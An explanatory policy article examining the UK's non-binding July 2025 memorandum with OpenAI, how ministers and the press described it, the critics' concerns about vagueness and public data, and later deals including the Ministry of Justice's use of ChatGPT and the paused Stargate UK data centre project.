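# The UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI and its critics

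## What the government and OpenAI signed

On 21 July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, signed a memorandum of understanding about AI in Britain. The memorandum, a written statement of shared intent, is about 500 words long and expressly not legally binding. It covers the use of AI in public services and business, the building of data centres and other infrastructure, and the exchange of technical information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Critics soon called it vague and said it showed that ministers had grown too close to an AI company. Ministers replied that they had given away no data, money or contracts.

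### The plans and institutions behind it

The memorandum grew out of DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published on 13 January 2025 to expand computing capacity and the use of AI in the UK. Kyle had commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, who argued in it that Britain should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. His reasoning was partly defensive. If AI kept improving, a country would need a stake in it to help shape science, technology and work, or others would make those decisions abroad.

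Ministers responded the same day in a document with the same title, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They promised a new government function to form partnerships with AI companies. It might offer them support through AI Growth Zones, possibly access to valuable data sets, help bringing talented staff to Britain, and introductions to the national security community. AI Growth Zones are areas where the government improves access to power and supports planning approvals so developers can build AI data centres faster. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire for the first, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) guidance, first published that April, allowed companies as well as local authorities to apply, so OpenAI did not need the memorandum to take part in one.

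Kyle signed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then in charge of AI policy. The memorandum also concerns the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Kyle renamed it and stressed risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The UK government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which also included an agreement with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, and a plan to seek more agreements with leading AI companies. A March 2026 ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), lists memoranda with Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere as well.

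Andy Burnham scrapped DSIT on becoming prime minister in July 2026, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Responsibility for the memorandum's subjects is now split between departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigns AISI and public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AI infrastructure and investment went to an enlarged business department. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had answered Parliament's questions about the memorandum, now works across the prime minister's office and the business department.

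### The text

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) consists of a one-sentence introduction, four numbered sections and a closing disclaimer. In the introduction, DSIT and OpenAI say they intend "to establish strategic partnerships" that speed up economic growth and improve people's lives.

Section 1 sets out aims. It uses "will" three times, each time in a prediction or a hope: that AI will be a powerful tool for citizens, that it will help with society's greatest challenges, and that the partnership will support the UK's goal of building "sovereign AI". The operative sentences are in the other three sections. Each of these opens with something the parties "will" do, then describes what the work "may" include.

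| Section | What the parties "will" do | What the work "may" include |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Public and private sector adoption | Collaborate to identify opportunities for using advanced models in government and business | Joint projects across departments, in areas such as justice, defence and security, and education technology; exploring uses in line with UK safety standards; AI skills workshops; partnerships to seek the public's feedback |
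| 3. Infrastructure | Work to identify potential routes to the Action Plan's infrastructure priorities | Exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones; other joint efforts on training, evaluating and deploying new models; exploring AI-enabled research facilities |
| 4. Technical information exchange | Collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks, and to mitigate those risks | Expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI to include a new programme for sharing technical information; spreading knowledge across government; exploring safety research; developing safeguards |

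In the sentences from sections 2 and 3, the firm verb applies only to looking for opportunities. Officials and OpenAI staff could meet, list ideas and build none of them, and still have done what those sentences describe. Section 4 goes further because mitigating a risk is a result, while identifying an opportunity is only a step towards one. But the parties do not specify which risks they mean or how much mitigation would be enough.

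The memorandum uses "may" for every concrete project, such as a tool for the courts or a data centre. Some are hedged twice. The work "may include exploring" OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, so the parties could explore the idea and drop it while remaining within the text. A sentence in section 2 reads "This means demonstrating best use of cutting-edge technology in the UK" and goes on to mention resources for British developers and start-ups. It looks firmer, but "this" refers to the joint projects in the previous sentence, which are only possible.

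People use "sovereign AI" loosely for a country's ability to build, host or control the AI it depends on. In section 1, the parties use it in a weaker sense, to mean that the UK should keep driving critical research and take an active part in developing the technology. This sense does not include ownership or control. The parties do not define "sovereign solutions" to the country's hardest problems in section 2, or "UK sovereign capability" in section 3. Clifford's earlier Action Plan was stricter about computing power. It called capacity "sovereign" if the public sector owns or allocates it, and "domestic" if private firms own and run it in the UK. By those definitions, a data centre that OpenAI used in a Growth Zone would count as domestic, unless the state could allocate a share of its capacity.

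The disclaimer is two sentences long. In the first, the parties call the memorandum "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves existing and future contracts as they are. In the second, they say it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", meaning decisions about how public bodies choose and pay suppliers. Taken literally, this means only that the memorandum will not count against a later purchase, but the parties probably meant that it should not affect one either way. A DSIT spokesperson gave roughly that reading in Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*, saying that any future procurement would have to follow the usual processes.

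The memorandum contains no sum of money, deadline, end date or named project. It gives outsiders no way to measure success and includes no arrangement for reviewing the work or reporting on it to Parliament.

The memorandum also has no terms on data, although ministers had raised the possibility of offering data sets to partner companies only six months earlier. In a written answer that September, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), Narayan wrote that the memorandum "does not grant access to public data or commit the Government to any expenditure". That is accurate, but the memorandum does not rule out access either, and it leaves open what a later agreement might contain.

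### What the press releases added

The government and OpenAI both published announcements on the day of the signing. OpenAI's followed the memorandum's text more closely than the government's did. It described the memorandum as including "non-binding commitments to explore" the use of models in government and business, routes to the infrastructure priorities, and a wider partnership with AISI (OpenAI, 2025). The company's announcement did not mention justice, defence or education.

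The government's release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, uses firmer language than the memorandum. Its opening summary states that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with AISI, while the memorandum lists a new sharing programme among the things the work "may" include. The stronger wording has some basis, since section 4 of the memorandum does have a firm sentence about improving the understanding of capabilities and risks, and OpenAI could hardly help with that without sharing information. But the memorandum does not specifically promise "more" information. The release also states that the partnership "will explore" where to deploy AI in justice, defence and security, and education technology, while the memorandum again uses "may".

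The release also covers matters that the memorandum omits, including OpenAI's London office, which comes first in the headline. OpenAI had opened the office in 2023, its first outside the United States, and by July 2025 employed over 100 people in the UK. It now planned to expand and promised details later in the summer. In its own statement, OpenAI placed this plan "alongside" the agreement, which is more accurate because the memorandum doesn't mention offices or staff. It doesn't mention investment or jobs either, though Kyle said in the release that the partnership would create "high-paid tech jobs" and drive investment in infrastructure.

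The memorandum allots OpenAI no money. Officials mentioned up to £500 million for sovereign AI, to be spent on "backing national AI champions and partnering with world leading companies like OpenAI", which a quick reader might take to mean that some of it was meant for OpenAI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report of January 2026 describes the £500 million as funding to back UK AI companies. The notes at the foot of the press release do repeat the disclaimer in full and link to the memorandum.

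Much of the press worked from the release. Babu's Reuters report, *OpenAI and UK sign new AI agreement to boost security, infrastructure*, said that OpenAI "will share technical information" with AISI "as part of the agreement". This presented the government's interpretation of the deal as one of its terms.

Other reports got the signing date wrong. City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* says Kyle and Altman signed on a Tuesday, and BTW Media's *UK demands clarity over OpenAI deal* gives 23 July. The government had already published the full document when BTW Media wrote of "undisclosed" terms and of MPs who wanted it published. The GOV.UK page for the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) shows publication on 21 July 2025 and no later updates. Anyone who wanted to know more about the deal could still fairly complain about how little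 the document contained.

### OpenAI's models were already in Whitehall

Civil servants were using OpenAI's models before Kyle and Altman signed the memorandum. The government's AI team, the Incubator for AI, had built Humphrey, a set of tools for officials. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations. A large consultation can bring in thousands of free-text answers, which officials would otherwise read and count by hand or pay a contractor to analyse.

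According to the record DSIT published on 14 May 2025, Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It instructs the model, step by step, to judge whether each reply agrees with the proposal, list themes, merge duplicates, reword the themes neutrally and match each reply to the themes it touches on.

The team compared Consult with two policy advisers, who each reviewed 200 replies to each of three questions. It treated a senior adviser's answers as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether a reply was for or against the proposal, which DSIT called comparable to the two advisers' rate. It matched 62% of the time on themes, compared with 70 to 73% for the advisers. The work took three minutes instead of six hours. In the July release, officials described a tool that does in minutes what takes officials weeks. Two months earlier,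 Consult was still in early development, with a small group of test users.

DSIT also recorded that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see the consultation data or train models on it. Officials entered "No" under external suppliers. The Incubator had written the tool itself, but it depended on a model that OpenAI made and Microsoft supplied.

Consult was one of several government tools that used OpenAI's models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work without permission, obtained a list of the models behind the Humphrey tools through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025) published it a month before the memorandum. Consult used OpenAI's GPT models, as did Lex and Parlex, two tools for work on legislation. Redbox, a general assistant for civil servants, used GPT alongside Anthropic's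 Claude and Google's Gemini. Outside the Humphrey set, the government had also built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology to give small businesses advice from GOV.UK. Officials were therefore already using OpenAI's models for two purposes described in section 2 of the memorandum: helping civil servants work more efficiently and helping small businesses find their way around public services.

The Guardian reported that the government had no overarching commercial agreement with OpenAI for any of this. Departments paid for what they used through existing cloud contracts and could switch to another company's model when a better or cheaper one became available.

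## Non-binding, vague and unmeasured: three separate criticisms

Critics of the memorandum often conflated three complaints. An agreement is non-binding if neither party can enforce it in court. It is vague if readers cannot tell from the text what would count as keeping it, and unmeasured if nobody has set a test of success or promised to report the results.

An agreement can have one of these faults without the others. A contract that obliges a supplier to use "reasonable endeavours" to improve a service is binding, but lawyers may disagree about what it requires. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments that included publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Anyone could check whether a company had published on time, although no court could enforce the promise. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), an MP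 asked in July 2025 whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments with its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by them.

A company's share of a target can also be vague even when the target itself is easy to count. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026) cites an ambition to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Synthesia, a British AI video company, "intends to support" that ambition, but readers cannot tell how many of the 10 million it is responsible for.

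Most of the July 2025 critics complained that the agreement was vague. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called it "very thin on detail", as Computing reported. Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group, called it "hopelessly vague", according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*. The complaint about measurement came mainly from the press. Computing found no performance indicators or any other way to judge success, and said the same of a deal the government had made with Google earlier that month. City AM stressed the lack of a legal enforcement mechanism. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, objected instead to the hype around AI, and thought it "just crazy" to sign a memorandum with an AI company at all.

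Some of the coverage treated the memorandum's non-binding status as the cause of its other faults. Computing attributed the missing metrics to it, and Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* attributed the "nebulous" tasks to it. The Seoul commitments are a counterexample to both explanations. DSIT and OpenAI could have included dates and numbers in a voluntary document but chose not to.

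### Not legally binding

The objection to a non-binding agreement rests on the premise that people can rely on a promise only if whoever made it would lose something by breaking it. Neither DSIT nor OpenAI would face a legal penalty for dropping any part of the memorandum, so on this view the public has no good reason to count on the data centres or safety research that ministers advertised.

The premise is too strong, because openly dropping a clear promise damages a minister's or company's reputation. But that happens only when outsiders can tell that someone has broken the promise. They would struggle to tell here, because so much of the memorandum describes only what the parties "may" do.

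The same lack of obligation also helped the government, because it left ministers free to deal with OpenAI's rivals. Engadget pointed out that if Anthropic offered a deal on its Claude models, the government could take it. DSIT continued to work with Anthropic, choosing it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic said the assistant would start by helping people find work and training. The memorandum also committed no public spending and left any later contract to the procurement rules. Some campaigners complained to the press about the absence of binding procurement processes, but DSIT had not bought anything to which they would apply. Asked in March 2026 about fair access for British firms, Narayan cited a new AI Commercial Strategy, meant to help departments choose how to buy AI and to support smaller companies, according to Parallel Parliament.

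This defence applies better to the government's commitments than to OpenAI's. A binding promise to buy from OpenAI would have shut out competitors, but OpenAI could have made a binding promise to give AISI early access to its models without that effect. Such a promise would have cost the Treasury little beyond the testers' time, though OpenAI might have refused to sign it or asked for something in return.

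### Vague, above all about data

Onwurah and Foxglove argued that the memorandum was too vague to scrutinise. It named no projects and set no terms on data, so MPs and the public could not tell what it allowed or judge whether it was a good deal.

Supporters called the memorandum a prudent early step, and the government said more detail would follow, according to City AM. It is reasonable for details of projects to come later, since the two parties have only agreed to look for ideas, but DSIT could have specified at the outset what data OpenAI would not receive.

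Public data became the main worry. The BBC reported that the agreement "could give OpenAI access to government data". Onwurah wanted the government to be open about which public data OpenAI could use for training, and to guarantee that the data would stay in the UK and under UK data protection law. She hoped ministers had learned from the procurement failure behind the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. She said people were not convinced that the technology giants were on their side, and needed to be confident that the government was.

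Martha Dark, Foxglove's co-executive director, said the government holds a "treasure trove of public data" and that OpenAI would profit enormously from training the next ChatGPT on it. She concluded that Kyle wanted to put "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse". Her claim about the data's value is plausible, since many official records are not on the open web, where AI companies have gathered much of their training text. But her conclusion also depends on the memorandum giving OpenAI a way to obtain the data, and nothing in its text does so.

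The suspicion had some basis in what ministers had written elsewhere. In January they had suggested data sets for partner companies, and in February they had signed a memorandum with Anthropic that mentioned Britain's "data assets" as a strength that scientific work could build on. Gordon Fletcher of the University of Salford told the BBC that the OpenAI partnership might free skilled public servants for harder cases, but he also wondered whether the parties could manage it openly and with minimal data from the public.

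In reply, a DSIT spokesperson said the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets", Computing reported. An MP then asked what the department was doing to protect public data when it worked with a commercial company. In his answer of 17 September 2025, published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan repeated the denial and cited only safeguards in existing law, none of them specific to OpenAI. He said organisations must obey data protection legislation, the Information Commissioner's Office can investigate and take enforcement action, and individuals have legal recourse if someone misuses their data.

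The denial covers only the memorandum, so a department could later agree its own data terms in a contract with OpenAI without contradicting the denial. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said that questions about contracts between OpenAI and a department are for that department. An MP who wanted to know about all such contracts would therefore have to ask each department.

Data protection law doesn't close the gap either, because it applies only to personal data. It doesn't cover weather records or geological surveys that identify nobody, though these may be valuable to an AI developer.

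The word "access" also does not distinguish between processing data and training on it. In Consult, an OpenAI model processes the public's replies, but OpenAI cannot train on them. A future contract might keep or relax that restriction. Onwurah asked specifically about training, so a promise about training alone would have answered her more precisely than a general denial of access.

She got part of what she wanted on storage. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* announced that, from 24 October 2025, British customers could choose to keep their data in the UK, but a department would still have to make that choice. On openness, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords in February 2026 that the government's main way of informing people about data in AI systems was its algorithmic transparency records, according to the data protection page of Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*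 (2026). These records, which include DSIT's for Consult, can be informative, but they describe tools that officials have already begun to build or buy, which is late for anyone who objects to the terms.

### No measures of success

Computing's complaint about metrics implies an argument about accountability. People can hold ministers to account for a partnership only by comparing its results with its aims. DSIT and OpenAI set no aim precise enough for that comparison, so ministers can present almost any outcome as a success.

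One possible reply is that people should judge the partnership by its work. An MP tested this in March 2026 by asking whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. On 18 March Narayan referred the MP to the published memoranda and gave examples of current work, according to the procurement page of Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic was developing the GOV.UK assistant, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". AISI was finding vulnerabilities in developers' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with dozens of them before release.

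Narayan named no agreed deliverables and did not say whether any existed. His examples are evidence of real collaboration, and the repaired vulnerabilities matter. But a minister who picks examples afterwards can leave out failures, which is harder to do with a list agreed in advance. It is also unclear how much the memorandum contributed to the security work, because OpenAI and AISI were already partners when Kyle and Altman signed it. The Ministry of Justice example is too vague to check because Narayan did not identify the businesses or the support they would receive.

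### How other agreements compare

Much of the vagueness came from a shared template. The disclaimer at the end of OpenAI's memorandum matches, word for word, the one in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), including the odd phrase "prejudice against future procurement decisions". DSIT was still using the template almost a year later, when its June 2026 memorandum with Synthesia opened with the same statement of intent as OpenAI's. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) has nearly the same disclaimer.

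Other companies signed firmer texts on the same template or close to it. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), published five weeks before OpenAI's, Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it "will" support two government fellowship programmes and give the fellows access to its latest models. The fellows could confirm whether it had done so. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) deals only with AI in telecoms networks, and its signatories said they would settle resources and timelines later.

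The most specific is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published that December.

| Company and date | Most specific contribution from the company | Timing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Possible use of its index of how people use its models at work | None | Privacy as a guiding principle |
| NVIDIA, June 2025 | Intended access to its AI Aerial platform for university researchers | Left to later agreements | Possible UK telecoms data sets, with transparent governance |
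| Cohere, June 2025 | Models and expert support for fellows on two named programmes | None | No terms on sharing |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible programme for sharing technical information with AISI | None | No terms on sharing |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to named science tools for UK researchers, and to its frontier models for AISI | 36 months | No personal data without a data sharing agreement |

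OpenAI's memorandum is among the loosest in this group, along with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's addresses several of the July complaints. Besides the fixed term and the data clause, it states plainly that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any procurement competition. It is still non-binding, much of it is still about exploring, and it contains no targets. The reaction to the OpenAI deal may have prompted the extra terms, or Google's lawyers may have asked for them. The extra terms did not become standard, since the later ElevenLabs and Synthesia texts have neither a fixed term nor a clause on sharing data.

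The detail in the DeepMind memorandum allowed Parliament to ask about specific commitments. In February 2026 a member of the Lords asked whether the government had fully implemented the memorandum and who would oversee access to AI data sets. Baroness Lloyd replied that many of the commitments, including those on data sets, were in their early phases, according to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026).

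A loosely worded memorandum can still lead to concrete work, as Anthropic's did when it resulted in a named product. But Anthropic's memorandum singled out how citizens find government information online, so a careful reader could have guessed where the work would begin. Readers could not have made a similar guess from OpenAI's list of possible fields.

OpenAI's agreement with Chile, which the company announced on 17 November 2026, has much the same weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reported that it is non-binding, contains no commitment to invest or buy, and leaves a joint team to set goals and a first work plan. The Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, in a report carried in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), said the three-page text it saw lists products the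 parties will consider, including the coding tool Codex, and provides for monthly working meetings between OpenAI and the science ministry. The Chilean text is therefore more specific than the British one about products and procedure, but not about results.

The Chilean agreement does not mention state databases, and Chilean politicians reacted much as Onwurah had. Gael Yeomans, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, wanted to know whether OpenAI would have access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. The agreement does at least state that future contracts will set the terms for handling data, which British readers had to infer from the memorandum's disclaimer and the department's replies.

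OpenAI can be more specific when it announces funding. In May 2026 it promised Singapore more than S$300 million and over 200 technical jobs (OpenAI, 2026). That partnership also rests on a memorandum of understanding, according to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI).

### Rewriting one clause

In section 4 of the British memorandum, the parties' work "may include" expanding OpenAI's partnership with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information. The version below is an illustration, and neither party has proposed it:

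> From 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027, OpenAI intends to give AISI at least 15 working days to test each new model for which it publishes a safety report, before releasing that model to the public. By 31 January each year, DSIT intends to publish the number of such models, the number AISI tested and the days it had for each. Either party may withdraw by publishing a notice. This pledge is not legally binding.

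The government would gain a result to show Parliament, and AISI could plan its staffing around a known testing period. But ministers would have to publish the results in bad years as well as good ones, and AISI would need testers ready whenever OpenAI finished a model. A company embarrassed by the results could also withdraw altogether, leaving AISI with less access than it had under an informal arrangement.

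A record of meeting pledged deadlines would be better evidence of OpenAI's good faith than "non-binding commitments to explore". But the pledge could delay a release by up to three weeks, perhaps while a rival without one went ahead, and any missed deadline would embarrass OpenAI publicly.

OpenAI could still meet the 15-day requirement with a restricted version of the model, or publish fewer safety reports so that fewer models qualified. Officials would have to negotiate definitions to prevent this, which takes time and may explain why both sides preferred "may include". The clause would not deal with public data either. DSIT could have done so by adding a sentence like the one it later agreed with Google DeepMind, extended to cover non-personal data and training.

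## What followed in public services and data centres

DSIT and OpenAI named no projects in the memorandum, so OpenAI can credit the memorandum with almost any deal it makes in Britain, and a minister can say a failed project was never part of it. Critics can likewise blame the memorandum for a contract that a department would have signed anyway, or dismiss a real result as a coincidence.

Each later event should be judged on whether it would count as delivery under the memorandum's text and whether any evidence shows that the memorandum caused it. The text is so broad that most deals between OpenAI and a British public body would count. Cause is harder to show, because it would take something like a record of officials and OpenAI staff proposing a project in talks under the memorandum, and neither side has published one. The memorandum cannot have caused the Humphrey tools' use of OpenAI's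 models, which began before July 2025.

### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to give 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of its chatbot for large organisations. OpenAI said staff in an earlier ministry pilot had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and justice secretary, promoted the agreement at an OpenAI conference in London.

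This would count as delivering on the memorandum. The ministry did not sign it, but the parties had listed justice as a possible area for joint work and wanted AI to help civil servants work more efficiently.

The evidence that the memorandum led to the new agreement is much weaker. OpenAI began its announcement with the memorandum and said the agreement was "building on this momentum", but the ministry was already using ChatGPT Enterprise. In mid-August Hasford (2025), in *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice*, described using it to draft, summarise and criticise many versions of the ministry's AI strategy. ChatGPT produced the first version, and the team also spent months consulting people inside and outside the ministry. The ministry had launched the finished strategy by 12 August, three weeks after Kyle and Altman signed the memorandum, so staff were almost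 certainly using the product before the signing.

The ministry also had its own reasons to buy more. Dunton (2025) reported in *'AI for all'* that the ministry's strategy promised every employee a secure AI assistant by December. The memorandum may have eased the move from a pilot to a larger purchase, but there is no published evidence that it did.

The likely contract appears on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's contracts register. The ministry agreed to pay CDW, a technology reseller, £6,753,400 for "Foundational AI Tool" licences over two years from 1 October 2025. The notice does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT, but City AM connected it to the ChatGPT agreement, according to *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (Kirkwood, 2025). The dates fit. However, if the contract covered only licences for 2,500 people, the price would be about £1,350 per person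 a year, so it may cover other tools or more users.

Kirkwood argued that OpenAI had promoted generative AI in public services and then "effectively put itself to the top of the procurement queue". The ministry bought through a framework agreement, an established route under which a public body buys directly from pre-approved suppliers or holds a small competition among them. That is consistent with DSIT's assurance in July that any purchase would go through the usual processes. It doesn't fully answer Kirkwood, because resellers can compete to supply a product the buyer has already chosen. But the early pilot is evidence against the idea that the memorandum gave OpenAI priority, and the ministry was also testing Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

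Microsoft's assistant became more widely available at the Ministry of Justice than OpenAI's. By autumn 2026 every employee had Copilot Chat as the basic assistant, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a review of the strategy's first year. The ministry kept ChatGPT Enterprise for complex reasoning, research, coding and specialist work, and was still evaluating it before deciding on future use.

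It is hard to tell from the published figures what ChatGPT itself achieved. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Assistants* reported that more than 2,000 people in the pilots saved about 30 minutes a day on average, but it combined the results for ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot. The government's announcement of the OpenAI deal also cited a saving of 240,000 working days a year. That was an upper estimate for AI across the whole ministry, including Justice Transcribe, a tool the ministry built itself to transcribe and summarise probation meetings. Staff used it to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and September 2026.

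### Storing data in the UK

OpenAI announced its UK storage option alongside the justice agreement. The option covered ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version of ChatGPT and the service developers use to build on OpenAI's models. The Ministry of Justice would be its first customer.

OpenAI linked the change to the memorandum's aim of expanding sovereign AI. The government's press release, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal* (2025), credited the company's "ongoing partnership with the Ministry of Justice" and did not mention the memorandum. Both explanations could be partly right, but the government's is more convincing. The ministry holds court and probation records, so it had an obvious reason to want its data kept in Britain, as did OpenAI to satisfy a paying customer.

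In the memorandum, the parties recognised the importance of "UK sovereign capability" but agreed nothing about where OpenAI would keep data. The government went further in October and told businesses that they could use "secure, sovereign servers". Kirkwood objected that having servers in Britain does not give Britain control over an American company. Under the US CLOUD Act, American law enforcement can compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. Storing data in the UK can still help customers meet rules about where their data must be kept, but it gives the UK sovereignty only in the sense that the data is hosted there.

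### The reply about trials

In March 2026 DSIT said in a freedom of information reply that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. This seemed to contradict OpenAI's account of progress.

DSIT's reply and the Ministry of Justice agreement are compatible. The ministry ran its own pilot and made its own agreement, and DSIT only had to search its own records to answer a freedom of information request. The justice pilot had also almost certainly begun before the memorandum existed, so even an official who knew about the pilot could reasonably have said that it was not "under" the memorandum.

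UKTN's headline is therefore broader than the evidence. The reply does not rule out that other departments tried OpenAI's products, or that DSIT and OpenAI worked together in other ways. The memorandum allows for workshops, meetings and the exchange of technical information with AISI, and an official might not call any of these a trial.

The request came from Valliance, which describes itself as an "AI-native" consultancy. Its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, said Britain had plenty of ambition and spending but struggled to deliver, and warned that businesses would hesitate if the government's flagship partnerships showed no progress. Valliance has a commercial interest in that argument because consultancies sell help with delivery. That interest may explain why the firm asked specifically about trials, but it does not make DSIT's answer less reliable.

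The government's case for progress rested partly on work at the Ministry of Justice, which Narayan cited that same month when an MP asked about deliverables. This is awkward for ministers because the work began before the memorandum, in a department that did not sign it. Unless it counts as part of the memorandum, Narayan's example is not evidence of what the agreement achieved. In October, OpenAI had also left the memorandum's scope unclear by listing "our ongoing work through the MOU" beside its new public sector partnerships, as though they were separate.

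Seven months after signing the memorandum, DSIT had not tested any use of OpenAI's technology under it. This did not break the agreement, because DSIT and OpenAI had promised only to identify opportunities. But anyone who expected new uses soon because of the July press release had reason to be disappointed.

### Stargate UK

The largest project that OpenAI linked to the memorandum was Stargate UK, which it announced with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, around the time of Donald Trump's state visit. Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI, would expand its capacity at several sites. The only one the partners named was Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle that already had data centres. OpenAI would use chips supplied by Nvidia to run its models for customers who need their computing done in Britain, such as public services, banks and national security bodies.

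OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that the project "follows the MoU we signed with the UK Government". The company committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, potentially rising to 31,000 over time. This means it would consider paying to use the chips, and it gave no minimum number.

The government again used firmer language than the company. *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* (2025) said OpenAI would "take up to 8,000 GPUs" early the next year. The government's October release said up to 8,000 chips would be "deployed early next year" in the first phase. Someone who read only the government's statements could reasonably have expected working chips by the spring.

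Stargate UK fits the memorandum's text better than the other projects because Cobalt Park was part of the new North East AI Growth Zone. But the text mentioned only exploring such zones, so OpenAI could fulfil that part without using any chips.

There is also more evidence that the memorandum led to Stargate UK than that it led to the justice agreement. The project came eight weeks after the memorandum and dealt with the same subject, and OpenAI connected the two. The memorandum was probably not the only cause, though. OpenAI also described Stargate UK as part of OpenAI for Countries, its international programme for governments that want AI capacity at home, and as a step in the technology partnership between Britain and the United States. Several other American companies announced British investments alongside that partnership, worth a combined £31 billion, and OpenAI might well have joined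 them without signing the memorandum.

### The pause

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, after the quarter in which it had planned to explore taking the first chips. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

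The energy explanation is plausible. British industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). Nscale meanwhile put €695 million into a project in Portugal, where it will supply 66,000 Nvidia chips to a Microsoft campus. Britain also has a problem with power supply. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported on how long one project might wait for enough power.

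Regulation is a less convincing reason. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* said the concern was specifically copyright. The government had favoured an exemption that would let AI companies train on copyrighted work, but musicians and other artists objected, and in late March 2026 ministers adopted a holding position without one. That was a setback for AI developers, but OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run its models, not to train them, so the rules on training data should have mattered less to this project than the price of power.

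Others suspected that the main reasons lay outside Britain. Bloomberg Law noted that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before an expected stock market listing. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that the stated concerns were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He pointed to the listing, rising construction costs, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how soon AI would pay off. He also suggested that OpenAI might be pressing ministers to offer clearer support. OpenAI's statement fits that suggestion, since it named conditions for coming back, but nobody has produced direct evidence that this was the aim. Reasons inside and outside Britain could also have combined, since a country with expensive electricity was an obvious place to start if OpenAI had to cut spending somewhere.

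Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the news disappointing but said it was "laughable" to blame regulation, because other European countries had similar rules and copyright disputes. He thought energy costs and overstretched global plans were more likely causes. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, put more of the blame on ministers. He said they had avoided the copyright question and left everyone uncertain, and he called for a general AI bill.

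### Cobalt Park and the £30 billion

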